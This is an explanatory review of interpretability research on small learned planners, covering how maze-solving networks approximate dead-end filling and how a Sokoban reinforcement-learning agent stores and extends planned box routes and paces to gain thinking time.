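Dead-end filling fails on loops because every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so none is ever a dead end. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) points out that choosing between the two sides of a loop requires distances to the goal. The paper's solver, which has an extra layer that settles into something like a map of those distances, solves 99.9% of 30×30 test mazes with loops.

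Like dead-end filling, DT-Net fails on mazes with loops because it leaves the loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues compared its output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The two outputs were identical, including the mistakes, for 98.8% of the mazes. This is much stronger evidence that DT-Net learned dead-end filling than a high success rate would be, because a network using another method would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. PI-Net's answers often looked similar but had pixels missing, so few matched exactly.

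Dead-end filling can solve mazes that don't start at a dead end, but DT-Net fails on more than a quarter of them, and it fails more often when the start has more exits. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that DT-Net has learned the algorithm only approximately. The 98.8% agreement applies to mazes that start at a dead end, as all the training mazes did.

DT-Net's internal workings also seem messier than textbook dead-end filling. Knutson and colleagues found that its internal state usually ends up alternating between two points (in 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and all 100 at 39×39) while the answer stays correct. Bansal and colleagues had thought that their networks converge to a fixed state. In dead-end filling, a filled square never has to change again. But when *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its answer had settled,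 the network solved none of the 9×9 mazes, perhaps because freezing interrupts the alternation. The test covered one network and 32 mazes per size, so it is not conclusive.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Removing 1% of the walls in the training mazes greatly improved DT-Net's overall accuracy, but the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify any algorithm in them. The original network may therefore have learned a simple algorithm largely because its training set was narrow and dead-end filling solved every maze in it.

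### Transformers with a map of the maze

Other researchers have looked for maze-solving algorithms in *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Like the recurrent solvers, these networks learn from solved examples. Each example is a text that lists which squares connect, names the start and the goal, and then gives the correct path, which the network learns to continue one square at a time.

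Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, 2023) studied a transformer that produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of 6×6 mazes. Linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze, wall by wall, from the activations at a single position in the text, just before the path begins. The researchers also found a component that picks out the squares one step away from the current one. Both findings are correlational, and the researchers left a full account of how the network solves a maze to future work.

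Spies, Edwards and colleagues intervened on the map a year later, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024). They trained two new transformers, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes, and read their activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Some features represented single connections between squares. Switching one on could make the transformer draw a path through a passage that wasn't in the maze. This worked in 35% of cases in the more accurate network. Switching features off was less effective in both networks.

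These networks therefore have a map and use it. But the map alone doesn't explain how they choose a route, because a network could combine the same map with dead-end filling, a search or a set of rules of thumb. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) similarly found that a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan uses an accurate internal street map to navigate, and argues that recovering the map is only part of the explanation.

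Researchers have proposed several route-finding procedures for transformers trained on related tasks:

- *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) suggests that its networks store, for each point in a graph, which other points are reachable from it, and merge these sets layer by layer. The stretch of path covered can then grow exponentially with the number of layers.
- In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a network trained to find shortest paths chooses its next step by distances between learned representations of the graph's edges.
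- *From Memories to Maps* (2025) looked for signs that its networks use the squares between the current position and the goal when they choose a move. It found none, and concluded that they don't rely on path planning.

Networks solve similar tasks in such different ways that success at finding routes is very little evidence of the method used. We can't assume without evidence that the maze transformers use any of these procedures.

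### An optimizer with very few possible goals

Garriga-Alonso had been looking for examples of mesa-optimizers. He concluded that his maze network is technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two squares marked as start and goal. Bansal and colleagues' experiment with the moved goal shows this. But the network can't be given any other kind of goal, such as passing through a third square, avoiding a hazard or preferring a scenic route. He therefore thought it was not very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, and the work led on to the Sokoban agent, which can also use extra computing time.

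It is debatable whether the maze network is even technically an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires both a search and an explicit objective. Dead-end filling could be called a search, because it narrows down the possible routes much as someone solving a sudoku crosses out digits, but it never scores or compares routes. The nearest thing to an objective is the pair of coloured squares, which comes from the input picture.

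Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on mazes with loops may be goal misgeneralization. The rules "mark the shortest path" and "mark everything that isn't a dead end" gave identical answers on every training maze, and the network learned something close to the second. This resembles the case of the cheese and the corner, but it is odd to call the second rule a goal. In a maze with loops, the network's answer often isn't a single path, and it is hard to say what the network would be trying to achieve. It seems better to say that the network runs a procedure even on mazes where the procedure doesn't work.

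That description is also unusually precise. As long as the start is at a dead end, a few lines of code predict DT-Net's entire output picture far more reliably than the regression predicts where the cheese-seeking mouse will end up. The drawback for testing detectors is that the network has hardly any objective to find.

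## The Sokoban agent: training, extra thinking time and pacing

Like the maze solvers, the Sokoban agent does better when it gets more computing time. It has more to work out than they do, because it has to move four boxes in a sensible order and one bad push can make a level impossible to finish. Unlike the maze solvers, it learned from rewards instead of solved examples.

### Irreversible pushes

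Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor and walls. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull boxes or push two at once. A level ends when every box is on a target square, and any box can go on any target.

To push a box to the right, the player must stand to the left of it. A box in the top-left corner has walls to its left and above it, so the player can never get into position to push it out. A box against the middle of a long wall can slide along the wall but never come away from it. If there is no target square along that wall, the level is lost.

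Other mistakes take longer to show. A box can stand on a target square and still block the only corridor to another target. A player who always makes the quickest push towards the nearest target will have some early successes and then get stuck. Good play therefore has to take later pushes into account, whether through planning or a large set of good rules.

### The network and its reward

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to play games such as Sokoban well without built-in planning machinery. Their agent had no simulator of the game and no search procedure. They looked for behaviour expected of a planner, such as coping with new levels, learning from relatively few examples and making good use of extra time, rather than defining planning by what happens inside a network.

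Their architecture is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a type of network with a memory. A ConvLSTM keeps a separate piece of memory for each square of a grid and updates it with convolutional filters. In the DRC, each layer stores 32 numbers per square in a memory c and another 32 in an output h. It updates them by

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

h_new = o · tanh(c_new),

where g is the new content on offer. The multipliers f, i and o, called gates, set how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it outputs. The layer computes g and the gates from the current picture, its own previous output and the output of a neighbouring layer.

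A DRC(D,N) has D layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. The best-studied agent is a DRC(3,3), so its internal state s goes through three passes for each move:

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, x_t), x_t), x_t).

Here x_t is the encoded picture of the level and F is one pass through the three layers. F uses the same weights on every pass, as in the recurrent maze solvers. Because the state carries over to the next move, the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole grid, so information can cross the board without travelling square by square. A final stage contains an actor and a critic, as in the cheese-seeking agent.

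Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt this agent and released it. In the accompanying notes, *Trained learned planners*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) list 1,285,125 weights for the DRC(3,3) and 987,525 for a DRC(1,1), which has a single layer that runs once per move. The two extra layers therefore account for 297,600 weights. At that rate, the three layers together have about 446,000, or roughly a third of the total, and most of the rest belong to the final stage. (The 2019 paper prints larger totals, some of which Guez and colleagues later confirmed were misprints.)

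The replication trained for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. Each level is 10×10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four target squares. The training reward has four parts:

- −0.1 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target square
- −1 for pushing a box off a target square
- +10 for completing the level.

The median solution on the training levels takes 30 steps, which would earn 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Training also discounts future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by 0.97^k, so the completion bonus of 10 counts for about 4 when it is 30 steps away. Both the step penalty and the discount therefore favor faster solutions. Guez and colleagues used the same discount but give the step penalty as 0.01, a tenth of the replication's.

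### Solve rates

Guez and colleagues graded the levels by having weaker agents attempt them. *Unfiltered* levels come straight from a level generator. *Medium* levels are ones that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times, with its memory wiped after every move. *Hard* levels are medium ones that a stronger DRC(3,3) also failed ten times.

The DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. Several agents with partly built-in planning machinery did much worse. One with a learned simulator of the game solved 84%, and one with layers arranged like a search tree solved 57%. When tested on seven boxes after training on four, the DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance, while a DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

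Taufeeque and colleagues compared their DRC(3,3) with a ResNet, an ordinary deep network with no memory between moves. The ResNet has 3.07 million weights, more than twice as many as the DRC.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
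| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The gap is much wider on medium levels, but the comparison is somewhat biased against the ResNet. It has no memory, and these levels are in the set because another agent without memory failed them.

The best result on hard levels in the 2019 paper is 80% solved, by a DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and no repeats, after training on medium levels. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94%, but it took ten hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for the DRC(9,1). If these agents do search, they still solve fewer hard levels than a program written to search.

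### What thinking steps change

In a *thinking step*, the agent sees the same picture again and the game ignores the agent's move. The agent's internal state still updates, so each thinking step adds three passes through its layers. Guez and colleagues gave five DRC networks up to ten thinking steps at the start of 5,000 medium levels, and performance rose by about 5%. A plain LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out as a grid, did not improve.

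Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps produced a net gain of 4.7 percentage points in the share of levels solved. The extra time also made the agent fail some levels it would otherwise have solved.

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| No longer solved | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher total reward | 18.98% |
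| Solved both times, with the same total reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both times, with a lower total reward | 5.26% |
| Failed both times | 16.50% |

The extra time made no difference to the total reward on half of the levels. The more common benefit was a better solution to a level the agent could already solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a separately trained DRC agent. In tests on 1,000 levels from each of the medium and hard sets, the agent solved more levels when given up to five thinking steps.

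Levels that the agent first solves after more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions, so the extra time helps most where there is more to work out. The DRC(1,1) also solves more levels with extra thinking steps, but the solutions to those levels are not longer than average for it, which suggests that it is more limited in how it can use the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured difficulty by the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to find an optimal solution. This number had little or no correlation with the number of thinking steps the agent needed. If the agent searches at all, it probably doesn't search the way A* does.

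Most of the effect of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent learned better rules of thumb for medium levels and so needed the extra time less. There were also fewer medium levels left that it could solve only with extra time, since its solve rate without thinking steps rose from 47.9% at 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end of training.

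The gain from extra thinking time peaks at about six steps and falls slightly by sixteen. Taufeeque and colleagues also modified the agent to accept larger levels and ran it on puzzles designed by people. For most collections, two to four thinking steps helped a little and more did not. The agent needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, while it solved another with up to sixteen and failed it with 32 or more.

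### Pushing a box home too early

To see what goes wrong without the extra time, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded when each box reached its target square. On levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails with none, the agent without thinking steps places its first box four steps earlier on average.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Pacing Outside the Box* that thinking time also makes the agent place the second and third boxes later and the fourth earlier. The fourth-box result is harder to interpret because an agent that fails a level never has all four boxes in place at once.

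In one example, the agent without thinking steps pushes box C one square to the right, then goes back to push box A onto its target. Box B can then no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, the agent puts A in place first, and the level stays solvable.

A well-trained agent can still be greedy. Pushing a box onto a target now earns 1, while doing so four steps later is worth about 0.89 after discounting, and each of those steps also subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Most training levels are easy, and pushing boxes onto targets quickly usually solves them. An agent can therefore score well on average this way, even though it sometimes makes a level unsolvable.

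Thinking steps may also help by making the agent stand still, which prevents rash pushes in its first few steps even if it doesn't find a better plan. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this explains some of the improvement. They argue that it can't explain all of it, because even without thinking steps the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. This argument is only partly convincing, because the push that ruins a level can come well before any box reaches a target square, as the early push of box C shows.

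### Pacing

In another example, the agent starts without thinking steps and walks back and forth several times before it touches a box and solves the level. With six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour pacing. They count a *cycle* whenever the agent returns to a square without having moved a box since it was last there. They found 13,702 cycles, after merging overlapping ones, on the 50,000 medium levels in their validation set, so the agent doesn't pace on most levels.

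Pacing can raise the agent's expected reward, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and leaves the boxes where they were. Six steps lose 0.6 and completing the level earns 10, so before discounting, a six-step cycle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of completion by more than about six percentage points. Six thinking steps raise that chance by only 4.7 points on the average medium level, so pacing on every level would be a bad policy, but pacing only where extra time helps most could be a good one. Pacing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's inner objective ignores the step penalty.

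Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to pace because it gains computing time that way. Several observations support them:

- Cycles come early, when a wrong push would do the most damage. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues give a median starting time of 4 steps and a mean of 8.3.
- Six thinking steps at the start of a level remove about 75% of the cycles that would otherwise begin in the first five steps.
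- Thinking steps can stand in for a cycle. The researchers let the agent play until it was about to start a cycle of N steps, then gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after the cycle.
- The agent's plan improves faster while it paces. The researchers used a probe to read the future directions of the boxes from the network's activations. During cycles, the probe's F1 score rose by 1.40 percentage points per step. At the same stage of levels without cycles, it rose by 0.84.

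The third result is the strongest because it covers cycles at any stage of a level and tests whether the walking itself matters. The walking mostly doesn't matter, but thinking steps aren't a perfect replacement for it. After a real cycle, the next N steps were free of cycles in 98.8% of cases, compared with 82.4% when thinking steps replaced the cycle.

The probe result is weaker than it looks because the faster rise could come from the choice of levels rather than from the pacing. The agent probably paces on levels where its early plan is poor, and a poor plan has more room to improve.

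Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that their ResNet almost never goes in cycles, so training can evidently remove them. But training penalizes cycles very differently in the two networks. The ResNet has no memory, so if it returns to the same position, it faces the same choice again and may loop forever. For the DRC, a cycle lowers the score by a few tenths of a point.

None of this quite establishes that pacing is a strategy. The agent may simply move about until its internal state favours a particular push, and extra thinking time would end that indecision too. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues built with one box and two equally good routes, the agent took three steps along one route, turned round and took the other. It had little to work out there, so this looks more like indecision than a way to get more time to think. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent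 was in a cycle, but its F1 score was only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". They concluded that the network does not represent whether it is pacing.

Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by adding a "wait" move to the game and retraining agents with different penalties for it, some lower than the normal penalty for a step. If agents pace to gain time, those with a lower penalty for waiting should learn to wait instead of walking in circles. The penalty should matter much less if pacing is only wavering. But an agent that learned to accept a penalty for extra time could be using that time for something other than planning.

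### Planning or deeper pattern recognition

Each thinking step applies nine more layers of computation to the same picture, so six steps add 54 layers. Deeper networks can generally recognise more complicated patterns. Perhaps the agent recognises good and bad pushes from the layout of the board, and some of the patterns need more layers than one move allows. Extra time would then help the agent even if it never worked through a sequence of moves.

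Taufeeque and colleagues consider a version of this in which the agent needs time because its small filters see only a few squares at once. They give two reasons to doubt it. The averages and maxima over the whole grid already let information travel quickly, and the ResNet sees much more of the board in one pass but plays worse. It also has 27 convolutional layers, while the DRC runs nine per move, so depth within a single move isn't enough. They call this evidence weak, and it is, because the two networks also differ in memory and in how they reuse their weights.

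Other results fit the pattern-recognition explanation fairly well. The ResNet after a billion steps and the DRC(3,3) after 100 million both solve 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and they solve similar shares of medium levels, 50.0% and 47.9%. Taufeeque and colleagues found more generally that networks that do equally well on easy levels tend to do about equally well on harder ones. If the DRC had a planning method that the ResNet lacked, one might expect it to do better on harder levels even when the two networks did equally well on easy ones. When both solve 97.9% of unfiltered levels, the DRC does solve more medium levels, but its lead is modest, at 66.6% to 59.4%.

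Repeating the same layers doesn't seem essential either. When Guez and colleagues trained on medium levels, their DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than the DRC(3,3) but finished at 94% against 91.5%. The plateau after six thinking steps also doesn't fit well with an open-ended search, which should keep finding better solutions until it finds the best one. A search with room for only a few moves or plans could still level off early.

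Extra time also helps the maze network that appears to fill in dead ends, so the benefit is little evidence of planning by itself. The plain LSTM doesn't improve, which shows that extra time doesn't automatically help a recurrent network, but the networks that do improve may still not be planning.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a network plans. In the level that the agent ruined by pushing box C first, one network might work out that pushing C and then A would leave B stranded, and choose another order. Another might have a detector for boxes in awkward places that takes 30 layers to respond. Both would fail the level without thinking steps and solve it with six. They could also both learn to pace, or to wait if the penalty for waiting were small enough. Under Guez and colleagues' behavioural criteria, both might count as planners.

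The networks would differ in what their activations represent during the wait. The rise in the probe's score suggests that during that time the Sokoban agent builds a description of future box moves, which the second network wouldn't need. But an agent could build such a description one move at a time, without having a second plan to compare it with.

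## The Sokoban agent: how plans are stored and built

The Sokoban agent's internal state has the same layout as the board, so the natural place to look for a planned push is in the numbers for the square where it will happen. Two teams, both including Garriga-Alonso, looked there at about the same time. They trained probes to read the plan, then edited what the probes had found. A later paper used the network's weights to work out how it builds the plan.

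### Reading the plan square by square

For *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, an eighth as long as the replication. They probed every square of the board for two properties:

- *Agent approach direction*: the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

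Each property can also take the value "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after each game ended.

Each probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer's memory c holds for a square and scores the five possible answers, which takes 160 weights. A probe this small can't solve Sokoban itself. Probes given the picture of the board instead of the activations did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the picture probes a lot but the activation probes very little. The network therefore seems to store each planned move at the square it concerns. All three layers hold much the same information.

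When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to target squares. The routes often had mistakes, especially the routes for the agent's own movement. The researchers suspect that the network mainly plans box routes and adds the agent's movement where necessary.

The arrows also change during the first few steps. Several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from target squares. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few passes later, a longer route had replaced it. In another level, two routes led to the same target square until one switched to a different target.

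The researchers also changed some boards mid-level. When they put a wall across a planned route, a new route formed around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. Routes formed even on boards with no agent, although some of those routes later vanished. These are selected examples, mostly from handmade levels, so they don't establish how often each result occurs.

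In 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, which add 15 passes through the layers, and applied the probes after every pass. The F1 score, which compares the plan with what the agent later does, rose over the 15 passes in all three layers. The rise shows that the plan came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. It doesn't show that the plan improved, though the agent does solve more levels with thinking steps.

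A test with corridors links thinking time to route length. The researchers built levels with one box and one target square at the far end of a corridor, and another target at its entrance with a box beside it. If the agent pushes the nearer box onto its target first, it blocks the corridor and loses the level. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths.

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half the levels |
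|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

In the examples shown, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end, and the first move changes once the path reaches the entrance. The table fits a path that grows by about four squares per step. But any signal that spreads from square to square would produce a similar pattern, so the table alone doesn't show that the signal is a plan.

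### Forcing a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that contains the boxes. In the other, three boxes stand next to target squares and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

The edit adds a probe's weights for a given answer, w, to the memory g of a square:

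g′ = g + w.

At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" on squares along the short route. Until the agent made the first move of the long route, they also added the weights for that move's direction at the start of the route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

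| Edited layer | Longer walk: probe | Longer walk: random | Longer push: probe | Longer push: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, but their success rate varied widely among the five sets of random weights. They may work because they disturb every edited square on the short route, which could sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The result is clearest for pushes in the third layer, where the random edits almost never worked.

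In a harder test in their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues took positions from the hard levels and tried to change a single move to each of the other three directions. Their probes used all three layers and predicted box directions with an F1 score of 86.4% and agent directions with 72.3%. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

| Probe | Success over all attempts | Positions where at least one of the three directions worked |
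|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% |

They report the second figure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would have jammed a box, such as by pushing it against a wall it would later have to leave. The agent may have resisted them, but three tries will succeed more often than one anyway. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the average rates, at least one of the three would work in about 87% of positions for the box probe and 20% for the agent probe. The higher scores are therefore little evidence that the agent was avoiding bad pushes.

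Edits to the agent's own direction worked more than 90% of the time in one study and rarely in the other. The choice of levels probably explains much of this difference. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent follows its planned box directions when it has them and relies on agent directions otherwise. In Bush and colleagues' walking levels, the agent chooses its route before it reaches any box. Bush and colleagues also kept editing the short route at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

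### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels represent it. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's output h (32 in each layer) and sorted them into groups.

| Group | Channels | What the channels mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
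| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action at the agent | 4 | The next move, on the agent's square |
| Next action everywhere | 4 | The next move, on all squares |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly target squares, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups make up the 59 *path channels*. The other 37 channels mainly hold short-lived information. A box that has to go down twice and then right twice would appear as two active squares in a box-down channel and two in a box-right channel.

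Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, the short-term "right" channel is active on that square and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term channel keeps the later "down" move. Once the first box has passed, the suppression ends and the "down" move transfers to the short-term channel.

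To check their labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real activations, compared with 20.8% for predictions from the current board alone. The labels are less convincing for the combined channels, which are the largest group. Their correlation was 48.0%, not far above the 40.2% for channels with no label, and the researchers described one of them as "unclear" in their notes.

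An ablation supports the division into two groups. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture and the other channels. This removes a stored plan but leaves whatever the network can recompute.

| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
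| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because they involve equal numbers of channels. The path channels hold most of the information that the network has to carry from one step to the next, though evidently not all of it.

### Why the channels beat the probes

The researchers then edited the channels directly in 10,000 positions and counted how often they could make the agent take some other chosen action.

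| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action everywhere | 99.7% |
| Next action at the agent | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Box-direction probe (2024) | 82.5% |
| Agent-direction probe (2024) | 20.7% |

The top two scores are weak evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the next move and lie just before the network's final stage, so editing them is close to editing the output. Among channels that represent later moves, the improvement over the probes is large for the agent's movements but small for box movements, where the margins of error overlap. The score for agent movement is also lower than it might be, because the test included positions where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels have little influence in those positions.

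Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to probe training, which rewards accurate prediction. A probe therefore gives weight to any channel that correlates with the answer, including ones the network doesn't use for it, and an edit along the probe's direction changes all of those channels.

For example, channels A and B might both be high when a box is about to go right, while only A affects the agent's action. A probe could learn the formula 0.6A + 0.8B and predict very well. The smallest edit that raises its reading by 10 adds 6 to A and 8 to B. Most of that change goes into B, which has no effect on the move, and if B matters for something else, the edit may disrupt that too. Editing A alone avoids both problems. A probe trained only on path channels would directly test this explanation, since it should steer the agent better even if it predicts slightly worse.

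### How a route grows

The path channels represent moves so directly that the weights between them show how one planned move leads to another. These weights belong to the network's convolutional filters, or *kernels*, each of which covers a 3×3 patch of squares.

A corridor with six squares in a row gives the idea. The box is on square 2 and the target on square 6, so the box must leave squares 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the right. At first, filters that respond to the picture activate the box-right channel on square 2, where the box is, and on square 5, next to the target. Two *plan extension kernels* then fill the gap:

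- The forward kernel activates a square if the square before it on the route is active, so square 2 activates square 3.
- The backward kernel activates a square if the square after it is active, so square 5 activates square 4.

The two segments now meet. On their own, the kernels would go on to activate squares 1 and 6, but negative contributions from the filters that detect the box and the target cancel this. Walls also produce negative values, which stop routes from passing through them.

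Other kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that go straight, so the network tends to continue in a straight line. Because the forward and backward kernels encode where a box will be after a push, Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned model of how the game works.

This picture is tidier than the actual weights because it comes from averaging many kernels. Some individual kernels match the ideal pattern, but most are shifted or have an extra square or two.

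The network also has to turn the box route into a sequence of moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one agent-down channel copies a box-down channel, shifted up one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path to the box. Four channels then pick out the move at the agent's current square, and another four spread it over the whole grid, where the final stage reads it. After each move, filters that detect the new positions of the agent and boxes erase the completed part of the route.

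### One level, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues traced the process in a 20×20 level where the most obvious route leads to a dead end. The network finds the route like this:

1. Segments start at the box and at the target square. The first grows forwards and the second backwards.
2. The backward segment reaches a junction, D1. The box could arrive there by moving down from above or by moving right from the left. The straight-line kernel is stronger, so "down" wins and the segment continues upwards.
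3. It hits a wall at D2, turns into the box-right channel and continues until it hits another wall at D3.
4. The wall at D3 produces a strong negative value. D3 would come earlier on the box's route than D2, so the forward kernel carries the negative value from D3 towards D2 and erases the segment as it goes.
5. "Down" weakens at D1, which lets "right" become active there. A new segment grows to the left and joins the one coming from the box. By step 28, the channels show a complete route.

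The same kernels therefore extend a route when they carry positive values and prune it when they carry negative ones. The researchers call the pruning *backtracking*.

The competition at D1 comes from another set of weights. In the short-term box channels, each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others on the same square, so a direction that is slightly stronger quickly becomes the only active one. The researchers call this the *winner-takes-all* mechanism. It doesn't act on the long-term channels, so they can store a later move on a square that another box will use first.

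The researchers tested the competition in a level where a box had two equally good routes, right and then down or down and then right. Both routes appeared at first, but within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that these weights do the selecting, but it doesn't settle whether the whole process counts as search.

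### Forcing a wall to look passable

If negative values at walls cause the backtracking, changing them should prevent it. In the 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the negative activations around D3 with positive ones of the same size. The network then kept the bad segment and tried to connect its route straight through the wall.

They repeated this test in 512 levels. They looked for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Then they made the neighbour's activation positive and checked whether the planned square kept its own. It did in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. They expected a lower rate in the short-term channels, where negative values also take part in the competition between directions and help prevent pushes that would jam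 a box.

Making the neighbour positive removes the negative signal but also adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would pass on to the planned square anyway, so the test can't separate the two effects. Setting the neighbour to zero would isolate the effect of removing the negative signal. The figures also describe activations in cases picked for their sudden drops, so they don't show how often backtracking changes what the agent does. The D3 example is more persuasive evidence that backtracking affects behaviour, because the edit changed the whole route in the way the account predicts.

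### When the competition appears in training

The researchers also examined copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, they measured the average weight from a short-term box channel to its own direction, s, and to other directions, r. They combined the two as

(s − r) / (|s| + |r|).

The value is +1 when directions reinforce themselves and suppress each other, and −1 when they do the opposite. It was about −1 early in training, started climbing at 10 million steps, and reached +1 at around 19 million, less than 1% of the way through.

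The formula makes the change look more sudden than it was, because the result is exactly +1 whenever s is positive and r is negative, however close to zero they are. The weights had the right signs by 19 million steps, but they kept growing for the rest of training.

The timing fits the behaviour reasonably well, since most of the benefit from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. Similarly, they found that copies with more readable plans tended to gain more from thinking steps. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence that one produces the other.

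### Four more networks

The detailed account comes from one network, but Taufeeque and colleagues also trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights and labeled their channels automatically. All four have short- and long-term path channels and similar extension kernels, and most of them clearly show the winner-takes-all pattern. The new networks have 21 to 28 box-movement channels, compared with 31 in the original by the same kind of count.

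This makes it unlikely that the mechanism was an accident of one training run. But the comparison rests on correlations and average weights. The networks also share an architecture and a training set, so the comparison provides little evidence about what other kinds of network would learn.

### Larger boards

The recurrent layers apply the same filters across the whole board, so they can process a board of any size, but the final stage only works on 10×10 boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage, which has roughly 800,000 weights, with a simple readout that has 135. On medium levels, the readout produced the same action as the original stage 77.9% of the time.

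With this change, the agent solved some much larger puzzles designed by people.

| Size of puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 |

The largest levels the agent solved have three to four times the area of a training level. But it failed on some simple levels. In one design, the agent has to push boxes through zigzagging lanes with no difficult choices. It solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how many thinking steps it got.

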